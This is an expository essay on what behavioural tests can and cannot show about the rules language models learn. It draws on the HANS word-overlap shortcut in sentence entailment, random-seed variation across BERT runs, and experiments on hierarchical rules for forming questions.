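# Do behavioural tests show which rule a language model uses, and what do tests of interpretation add?

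## What a test score can and cannot say about a rule

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Researchers mostly study what a model has learned through behavioural tests, in which they examine only its outputs or the probabilities it gives to outputs. The intended rule is the generalisation that a test's designers want the model to have learned, such as that a verb agrees with its subject, or that people act on what they believe even when it is false. An alternative rule is a different generalisation that may give the same answers on all the data seen so far. Researchers call an alternative rule a shortcut if it rests on a surface feature that happens to go with the right answer.

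*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in ordinary text. A test that used only lists of 30 letters would have greatly overstated GPT-4's ability to count.

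### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem with infants and animals long before it arose with machines. Their main tool is the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as the set of internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, and performance as what the system does when someone prompts it to show that capacity. For a behavioural test, performance is the observed score, and competence is the general ability that the designers want to measure.

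Someone can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having that ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Firestone gives two examples of failure. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, yet in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control probably explains the dropping. In the second example, trainers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language in case his vocal tract was all that kept him from learning English. He still did not learn the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much better evidence of a missing ability.

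People often infer a language model's abilities carelessly from its test scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring method) for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) adds that validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. A score of 95% can be good evidence that the model will get similar items right but poor evidence about the rule behind its answers.

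### One story about a fork

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. In one story, Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. The right answer to "Where will Anne look for the fork?" is the kitchen, because she falsely believes it is still there.

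Suppose that a model also answers "kitchen". It has matched human behaviour, because people infer some mental state M from the story, the model outputs M′, and M = M′. Let f be the mapping people use to get from the story to an answer, and f′ the model's mapping. Matching the human computation requires f = f′. The answer "kitchen" does not establish this, because forks are usually in kitchens and a model that ignored Anne could still get the item right. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models arises because most positive claims rest on matching answers, while most negative claims rest on altered stories meant to expose a different computation.

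The fork story is an ambiguous item, meaning that the intended and alternative rules give the same answer. Swapping the rooms makes it a disambiguating item, on which the two rules give different answers. The fork starts in the bedroom, and Sally moves it to the kitchen while Anne is away. A model that tracks Anne's belief answers "bedroom", while one that goes by where forks belong answers "kitchen".

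More inputs helped here because the two rules give different outputs for some inputs. But two different procedures can compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. A tester cannot tell such procedures apart from correct answers, however many they collect.

### How far correct answers move the odds

When two rules give different answers for some inputs, Bayes' rule shows which test items help distinguish them. We start with even odds between the intended rule and one alternative, then multiply those odds by the probability of the observed answer under the intended rule divided by its probability under the alternative.

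On a test of 1,000 ambiguous items, both rules might predict the right answer to each item with probability 0.99. Each right answer then multiplies the odds between the rules by 0.99/0.99, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.01/0.01. Both ratios are 1, so if the odds start even, they are still even after all 1,000 items, whatever the score.

On each of ten added disambiguating items, the intended rule still predicts the right answer with probability 0.99, but the alternative rule does so with probability only 0.05. One right answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.05, or 19.8. Ten right answers multiply them by 19.8¹⁰, about 9 × 10¹², so the odds stand at roughly nine trillion to one for the intended rule.

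That number is correct only if the items are independent and the two rules are the only candidates. Ten stories written from one template may not be independent. If the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, they count as one item, and the odds are about 20 to 1. Suppose a third rule has the same prior probability as the other two and also predicts the right answer with probability 0.99 on all 1,010 items. The odds between the first two stay the same, but the probability of the intended rule is only about one half, because the results don't favour it over the third.

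For the fork story, one such rule is "name the first place the story mentions", which gives the right answer in both the original and the reversed version. It gives the wrong answer if Anne stays and watches Sally move the fork, because Anne then knows the fork is in the new place.

| Version of the story | Rule: where Anne last saw the fork | Rule: where forks usually are | Rule: first place mentioned |
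|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to bedroom, Anne away | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |
| Bedroom to kitchen, Anne away | bedroom | kitchen | bedroom |
| Bedroom to kitchen, Anne watching | kitchen | kitchen | bedroom |

The second and third versions together rule out both shortcuts, though a tester can only rule out the rules that somebody has thought of.

A wrong answer is also weaker evidence against the intended rule when the item is hard for reasons unrelated to the rule, as disambiguating items often are. Hu and colleagues describe a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", which testers altered by saying that the bag was transparent. Several models still answered that a person who looked at the bag would believe it held chocolate. Human participants also did worse on altered stories of this kind, although not as badly as the models. In the worked example, one wrong answer on a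 disambiguating item counts 95 to 1 against the intended rule (0.95/0.01). If the extra difficulty means that a model with the intended rule would get such an item right only half the time, one wrong answer counts less than 2 to 1 against it (0.95/0.5).

### Procedures that no answer can separate

The neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at several levels. According to Ku and colleagues, the computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate a solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used the example of a cash register, whose computational description is arithmetic, including the fact that the order of the items does not change the total. This description does not specify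 how the machine does its sums.

Authors differ on how they define the computational level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) equates it with the mapping from inputs to outputs. This definition is convenient for behavioural tests, because two rules that give different outputs for some input then differ at the computational level, and behaviour can in principle tell them apart. Two procedures that compute the same mapping differ only at the algorithmic level.

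A test score can separate two multiplication procedures only if they give different answers to some problem. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that stores every problem it has got wrong, along with the correct product, in a lookup table. This raises its score without changing its method. A pair of numbers outside the table would reveal this, so the table and a general method still compute different functions. Long multiplication and repeated addition compute the same function, because both give the correct product for every pair of whole numbers. Psychologists distinguish such procedures by reaction times and patterns of error, but errors help only when at least one procedure is imperfect, in which case the two no longer compute the same function.

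Whether a difference in method matters depends on the claim. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method for addition, even one that no human uses, is competent at addition, while a model with a giant table of memorised sums is not. That seems right for the claim that a model can add. The claim that it adds as people do needs evidence about the steps it takes, which even a perfect score does not provide. Inferring steps from behaviour is also a problem in studying people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that behaviour once taken as evidence for symbolic steps in human thought is much weaker evidence now that neural networks behave similarly.

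### Probabilities, minimal pairs and the limits of test loss

Language models offer testers something that most human subjects do not, a number for every possible answer. At each position the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole string is the product of these:

p(every child has studied) = p(every) × p(child | every) × p(has | every child) × p(studied | every child has)

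The bar means "given the preceding words". For simplicity, each word here counts as one token. Because the products are tiny, researchers usually add logarithms instead.

This makes it possible to test a model without asking it a question. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one of which a competent speaker prefers, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The tester computes the probability the model gives each sentence and counts the item as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Suppose that after "every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.001, and gives "studied" the same probability after either. The grammatical sentence is then 20 times as probable, and the model passes. A model that guessed at random would pass about half of such items. The fork story can be tested the same way, by comparing the probabilities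 of "kitchen" and "bedroom" as endings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model unable to answer in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities of its completions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests that string probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, though others dispute this.

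Probabilities are still outputs, so ambiguous items are still a problem. "Every child has" fits equally well with the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. Separating the two rules requires a pair such as "the child near the trees has" and "the child near the trees have".

The test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts fresh text from the same source as its training data, cannot settle which rule the model uses. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small network on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the ordering rule, so it never occurs in the training data or in test data from the same source. It is out-of-distribution, meaning that it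 differs systematically from the training inputs (inputs of the same kind are in-distribution). A model could still complete it so that the numbers match, as abaabb, but no completion of it affects the test loss. Two models can therefore both predict the language perfectly and still continue abaa differently. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that the data, even in unlimited amounts, do not single out one model.

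In the experiment, the network made the numbers match on 43.7% of the out-of-distribution prompts after ordinary training. A version trained with extra examples in which such prompts had mismatched completions did so on 0%, and a version trained with extra examples in which the numbers matched did so on 83%. The appendix to *Position* gives their losses on held-out strings as 0.0223 and 0.0199 respectively, compared with 0.0215 for the ordinary version. These losses are far too close to show how differently the three versions treat out-of-distribution prompts.

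The researchers made the versions differ on purpose, but individual runs of ordinary training also ranged from 34% to 63%. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) found large differences without any such intervention. One of their languages consists of strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's. They gave three types of network prompts that start with a, and checked whether the completed string had an even number of a's. An LSTM, an older design that reads its input step by step, did this 86% of the time, a newer design called Mamba 59%, and a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, 45%, where chance is 50%. Their test losses were 0.276, 0.274 and 0.277 respectively. The ranking is shaky because the Transformer's results varied enormously across only five runs, but the losses do not predict it.

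Unlike these toy models, real language models give every string at least some probability. Reizinger and colleagues' proof covers this case. They start with an idealised model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt. They then alter it only on strings that have the form of such a prompt, changing the probabilities of its two most likely answers just enough to swap their order, so that it gets the task wrong. Long prompts of that form are extremely rare in the training distribution, so the overall difference between the two models can be made arbitrarily small.

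What makes a trained network go one way and not the other, when the loss is indifferent, is its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training method to favour some solutions. Reizinger and colleagues liken it to a prior distribution over models. In the worked example with odds it would take the place of the even start, which was only a convenience. Nobody has a reliable figure for it in a large language model, so researchers have to look for further evidence about the rule:

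- Controlled test sets, whose items differ only in the feature under study, with other cues balanced so that a shortcut no longer pays.
- Interpretation probes, which test what the model takes an input to mean, or look at its stated rule, the rule it gives in words for its own answer.
- Extrapolation from few examples to out-of-distribution inputs, where rules that fit the examples equally well can part company.
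- Internal measurements, which are readings of a network's activations or attention, sometimes with an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state to see whether the output changes.

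## Sentence entailment and the word-overlap shortcut

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". In the sentence entailment task, also called natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction, or neutral. The intended rule is to work out what each sentence means and compare the meanings.

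Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced a benchmark for this task, now known as MNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English and paid online workers to write three hypotheses for each: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. This gave 433,000 pairs. They argued that the only difficult part of the task is extracting the meanings of sentences, including quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity. If so, a high score is a fairly direct sign of understanding. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), researchers for a time treated entailment tasks as an important way to decide which model understood language better.

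One of the first MNLI results should have raised doubts. A model that adds up the word vectors in each sentence, and so ignores word order, scored about 65%, compared with 36.5% for always choosing the most frequent label.

### Items on which the shortcut fails

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly by adding a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

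To test this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a controlled test set that targets three shortcuts. In the table, each shortcut after the first is a special case of the one above it.

| Shortcut | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Item where this is right | Item where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
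| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The items in the third column are ambiguous and those in the last are disambiguating. For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates of each kind and generated 1,000 items from every template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being odd, as it could with "The book read the student". Where an item depended on a verb taking a particular kind of object, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant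 use in MNLI's training set. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%.

They then tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT is a Transformer that Google trained on a large amount of text before it was fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI.

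| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" to almost every example in HANS. They did not do this on MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, so a general preference for that answer cannot explain the result.

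The difficulty of the items can't explain the models' errors either. HANS is hard for people. Online workers who passed some simple checks got 76% right, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, though three linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), while almost all of the models' errors were on "non-entailment" items.

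However, BERT did not strictly follow the overlap shortcut. It correctly answered 39% of the items with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of those that swap subject and object. HANS also has only 15 disambiguating templates, so it is closer to 15 independent tests than to 15,000.

### One hundred runs of the same training

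Those BERT scores come from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, both set by the random seed.

On 9,815 MNLI pairs held out from training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526.

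Their HANS scores were also similar on the ambiguous items, never falling below 93% for any of the three shortcuts. On disambiguating items they ranged from 1% to 14% for the subsequence shortcut and from 3% to 24% for the constituent shortcut. The large differences were in lexical overlap:

| Disambiguating item | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap: The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
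| Preposition: The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause: The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction: The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive: The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |
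| All five kinds | 5% | 28% | 55% |

This is direct evidence that a model's score does not determine which rule it follows. Two models that give different answers to the same items cannot be following the same rule, even if the shortcut has been described incorrectly. The evidence also goes further than that from the toy networks of Reizinger and colleagues, because the training data were ordinary English sentences that nobody had altered to produce a difference. Some networks trained to turn statements into questions vary between runs in the same way.

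A rough calculation shows why MNLI scores could not reveal the difference. Of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, 261 contradict the overlap shortcut. If the proportion is the same among the 9,815 held-out pairs, about seven of them contradict it. Getting all seven right instead of none would raise a model's score by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the 100 scores span 1.2 points.

It is harder to say what the better runs had learned. A model that scored 55% on the disambiguating items also got at least 93% of the ambiguous ones right, so it was not just guessing and must have been using more than overlap. No run had learned the intended rule, because even the best got only 4% of the passives right.

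Work on the networks' weights counts against the view that the runs share the same internal processing and differ only slightly in their threshold for answering "entailment". *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared pairs of fine-tuned models by measuring the loss on MNLI along the straight line between their weights. The loss rose to a peak between a model that relied on overlap and one that generalised better. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 BERTs by whether such a peak separates them gives essentially the same groups as dividing them by their lexical overlap scores. The groups are less distinct for the subsequence shortcut.

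*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* also found curved paths between the two groups along which the MNLI loss barely changes while the HANS loss rises and falls. This fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation for their 100 runs. They suggested that many solutions are equally good on MNLI and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one of them, so the solution a run reaches depends on chance.

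### Adding counterexamples to the training data

A model might fail on HANS because it cannot represent who did what to whom, or it may have that information but not have learned to use it, since the shortcut so rarely fails on MNLI. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed distinguishing these cases by training the model a little more on examples from the difficult test, then testing it on new ones. If the gap between its scores on the original and difficult tests closes and its original score holds, the problem was probably in the training data. They tried this on an earlier word-overlap test, whose designers had added "and true is true" to each hypothesis. For ESIM, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap.

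The same happened with HANS. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items of the same thirty types to MNLI, BERT scored 100% on all six groups of HANS items, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The objection is therefore right that a failure on HANS does not show that BERT is unable to learn the distinction, but the failure is still good evidence about the rule BERT had learned from MNLI alone.

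A perfect score after such training is ambiguous again, because BERT could have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving some types of item out of the added data and testing BERT on those. The training partly carried over to the types left out. BERT got 97% of the preposition items right, compared with 25% after training on MNLI alone, and 84% of the relative clause items, compared with 18%.

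The results for passives were very different. After training on MNLI alone, BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right ("The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors"). When the added data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, its accuracy on entailed passives fell to 0%. When the added data included only entailed passives, BERT got 0% of the non-entailed ones right. Both results fit a new shortcut, in which BERT gives every passive premise the label that passives had in the added examples.

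Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of numerical reasoning. ESIM closed the whole gap with only a hundred examples, though its MNLI score fell substantially. ESIM probably did not learn to reason about quantities from so few examples. Three simple rules score over 80% on that test, partly because 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled "neutral".

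In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added training examples that were less like the test. They made them by swapping subject and object in ordinary MNLI sentences, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 1,215 such pairs raised BERT's average on the disambiguating lexical overlap items from 28% to 73% and left its MNLI score at 84%. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositions, although the added pairs targeted neither. Adding randomly shuffled sentences did not help. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT already had much of the grammatical information and that the new examples taught it to use that information for entailment.

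The retrained BERT got only 13% of the passives right, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent passives poorly. Another possibility is that it learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis puts the nouns and verb in a different order from the premise. The order changes in the swap, preposition, relative clause and conjunction items but not in the passives, so a model using this rule would do well on the first four kinds and fail on the passives, roughly as BERT did. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order is unchanged. Entailed passives would be a useful further test, because their word order changes and the entailment still holds.

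### What recent models score

In these earlier experiments, researchers trained models specifically for entailment, whereas large language models usually get the task in a prompt, often with a few solved examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without examples and 73.2% with several. Madaan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, and found almost no HANS items in the training data they checked. But their prompt examples came from the benchmark itself, so the improvement is ambiguous in the same way as improvement from retraining on HANS-like items. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) avoided this by putting MNLI pairs in the prompt and testing on HANS, and found that models varied in how much they used grammatical information.

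The shortcut's pattern of errors has not disappeared. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 70.6% on HANS overall, with 98.9% on entailed items and 42.3% on non-entailed ones. Researchers also still study the problem in BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI after ordinary training and 9.5% on the disambiguating lexical overlap items. A method for finding shortcuts and training against them raised the second score to 54.3%, but with a spread of 18.9 points across only three seeds. *C2PO* (2025) claims near-perfect HANS performance for a model trained with its own method of removing shortcuts.

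In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), researchers identified parts of Gemma 3 1B, another small model, that help it link words across a distance in a sentence. When they multiplied the activity of those parts by 1.5, the HANS score rose from 52.3% to 54.9%. A rise is expected if the model has grammatical information that it underuses, but this one is small and the score stays close to chance.

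None of these HANS scores is for one of the largest current systems. The nearest evidence comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which removes all the nouns or all the verbs from MNLI pairs and measures how much of a model's advantage over chance remains. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 71.8% on 400 intact pairs. It kept 43% of its advantage without nouns and 60% without verbs. If chance is one in three, it still answered about half the pairs correctly with the nouns removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its advantage on MNLI by a measure that corrects for its preference for one answer, but 22% by plain accuracy.

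These figures show that a model can answer many MNLI items from part of the sentence, which is a weakness of the benchmark. They are weaker evidence about which rule a model follows when it sees the complete sentence. Removing the nouns leaves some pairs unchanged. For example, "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me" contain no nouns, so a model that compares their full meanings will still answer "contradiction".

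## Turning statements into questions

To make a yes/no question from "My walrus does move", English speakers put the auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does", "can" or "has") at the front: "Does my walrus move?" Some statements contain several auxiliaries, so there has to be a rule for which one moves. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands. English follows the hierarchical rule, so this is the intended rule and the linear rule is a shortcut. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compare the two on sentences like these:

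| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

Only the last statement is a disambiguating item. Its subject contains a relative clause, "who doesn't sing", which puts another auxiliary before the main one. To form the question correctly, a speaker has to treat "my walrus who doesn't sing" as a single phrase and skip the auxiliary inside it. Applying the linear rule requires only knowing the word order, so linguists use such questions to test whether a learner is sensitive to sentence structure.

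### The poverty of the stimulus

As Petty and Frank (2021) recount in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Chomsky argued in 1971 that children hear few disambiguating questions yet all arrive at the hierarchical rule, which suggests that humans have an inborn bias towards it. This is a standard example of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) lay out its steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A learner must find the correct rule among several candidates, and the input is too sparse and noisy to eliminate most of them. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway, so they must have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

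There is some evidence for both premises. By one estimate, less than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children are of the disambiguating kind. Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in their own corpus of speech and simple texts, using a filter they deliberately made too broad. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, younger children (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) got 38% of such questions right, and older ones (up to 5 years 11 months) got 80%. The children's errors usually fitted the hierarchical rule too. For example, a child might put the main auxiliary at the front and then repeat it in its original place.

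Critics dispute the conclusion. Many other constructions in English depend on phrases, so a learner with no bias specific to language might infer from them that questions do too. Neural networks are useful for testing this because researchers control everything a network reads. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the hierarchical rule from the input a child receives, innate grammar is not the only possible explanation. A failure is weaker evidence, since some other general-purpose learner might still succeed.

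### Training only on ambiguous sentences

The usual method comes from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). Researchers train a network from scratch on statements and questions that fit both rules, then test it on statements for which the rules give different questions. Ahuja and colleagues describe a version with 100,000 training items. In half of them, the network turns a statement into a question, and the subject never contains a relative clause. In the other half, it only copies the statement, and some subjects contain a relative clause. The network is therefore trained to copy sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", but never to turn one into a question.

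On the disambiguating test, the researchers score only the first word of each question. A network that follows the linear rule gets 0% and one that follows the hierarchical rule gets 100%, while both get 100% on new ambiguous items. A third rule, "move the last auxiliary", would also give the right answer for the walrus that doesn't sing, but the design excludes it because it fails on the training item about the dogs that do wait.

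McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on this task and on a second one about verb tense. Every design feature they varied changed how the networks generalised, including those with no obvious connection to grammar. Only tree-structured networks, which process a sentence according to a grammatical analysis supplied with it, tended to follow the hierarchical rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues took this to suggest that a learner needs grammatical structure in its architecture to generalise as people do.

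Petty and Frank then tried Transformers, with ten runs of each design. All the networks they trained got at least 95% of complete sentences right on ambiguous items. On disambiguating questions, the Transformers' median score for the first word was 0.03%, with little variation between runs. One recurrent design had a median of 32.9%. A Transformer that was merely confused by the longer subjects would sometimes have chosen the right auxiliary, so a score this close to zero is good evidence that it was applying the linear rule. The same happened with negation. The networks learned to put "not" in sentences such as "The bird will sing because the cat will swim". When the sentence began with "Because the cat will swim", they overwhelmingly put "not" in that clause instead of the main one.

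### Speech addressed to children

These sentences were artificial, and a child's input might contain cues they lack. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and Transformers on 8.5 million words of adults' speech to children, near the low end of what an American child hears by age three. The networks learned to predict the next word, and across ten runs of each design they did so better than a strong statistical baseline.

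The researchers made six versions of each question. Starting with "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they copied either the first auxiliary ("has") or the main one ("did") to the front, then deleted the first, the main or neither from its original position. The correct version, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second least common choice for both the LSTMs and the Transformers. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one. The two versions that depend only on sentence structure together accounted for 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the Transformers'.

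Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to produce questions from statements, using 10,870 pairs from the same kind of speech. On held-out pairs, the networks nearly always got the first word right. On disambiguating pairs, their answers fitted the linear rule better than the hierarchical one, but neither rule described them well. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually began the question with the same auxiliary, whether it came first or second in the statement. For others, they usually began with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. A test that offered only the linear and hierarchical questions would not have revealed these patterns.

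The results refute the claim that any learner that can capture the statistics of speech to children will also acquire the hierarchical rule. Some other general-purpose learner might still acquire the rule from such speech, but Yedetore and colleagues think it more likely that a hierarchical bias is necessary, since LSTMs and Transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available. However, the networks had no access to intonation, visual information, social interaction or meaning, any of which might help a child.

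### Longer training and a different objective

Later experiments weakened the case for a built-in bias, at least with artificial sentences. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training ordinary Transformers long after their scores on ambiguous items had stopped improving, and the networks began to generalise hierarchically. A tester who stopped when those scores levelled off would have concluded that Transformers learn the linear rule.

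Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the networks in this experiment also had a different training objective from those of McCoy and colleagues and of Petty and Frank. Take the statement about the dogs that do wait, followed by a marker that requests a question and then by the question itself. Counting punctuation, this is a sequence of 21 tokens. A language model learns to predict all of them by minimising

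−log p(s) = −Σᵢ₌₁²¹ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where sᵢ is the token at position i. The earlier networks learned by the sequence-to-sequence objective, which includes only the terms from i = 12 to 21. Such a network has to produce the question but never has to predict the statement.

Ahuja and colleagues trained Transformers with five different objectives, five runs each. Almost all scored close to 100% on ambiguous items. Those trained with the language modelling objective averaged about 76% on disambiguating English questions, and some runs scored 100%. No other objective reached that average on this task, even with networks of different sizes and shapes. The closest, which differs from language modelling only in leaving out the statement's tokens, averaged 60% with a deeper network, and three of its five runs were perfect. A recurrent network also generalised hierarchically when trained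 as a language model, so the earlier failures were at least partly due to the objective rather than a lack of built-in trees.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that harder training favours the seemingly more complicated rule because the linear rule is simpler only for choosing the auxiliary. A grammar with phrases may be the more compact description for predicting every word of every statement. They tested this on verb agreement by computing the posterior probability of different grammars, which is higher for grammars that are simpler and fit the data better. Transformers generalised hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior, but not in a case where the linear grammar had the higher posterior. This is a correlation over a few datasets, but it makes the idea of an inductive bias as a prior over rules somewhat more concrete.

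They also found that one network can contain both rules. Partway through training, a Transformer scored 30% on disambiguating questions. The researchers switched off some of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions in the text, and left all other weights unchanged. The network scored 100% with one selection of heads, and with another it scored 0% but still got every ambiguous item right, as the linear rule would.

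Training on ambiguous data probably produced both rules, although the search itself could have created them. The network's 48 heads allow an enormous number of selections, and the search for the hierarchical one used 100 disambiguating items. However, the same search found neither rule in untrained networks, and it found no linear selection in networks trained with 10,000 extra items that contradict the linear rule. The finding doesn't extend to networks with a single head per layer, where the search on average found neither rule even though the complete networks scored about 70%.

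### Centre-embedded sentences and random seeds

The training sentences matter as much as the objective. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the statements that a language model copied but kept its question items the same. Some statements were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In the others, any extra clause came at the end. The researchers trained 50 networks on each mixture of these statements, and all of them scored 100% on ambiguous questions.

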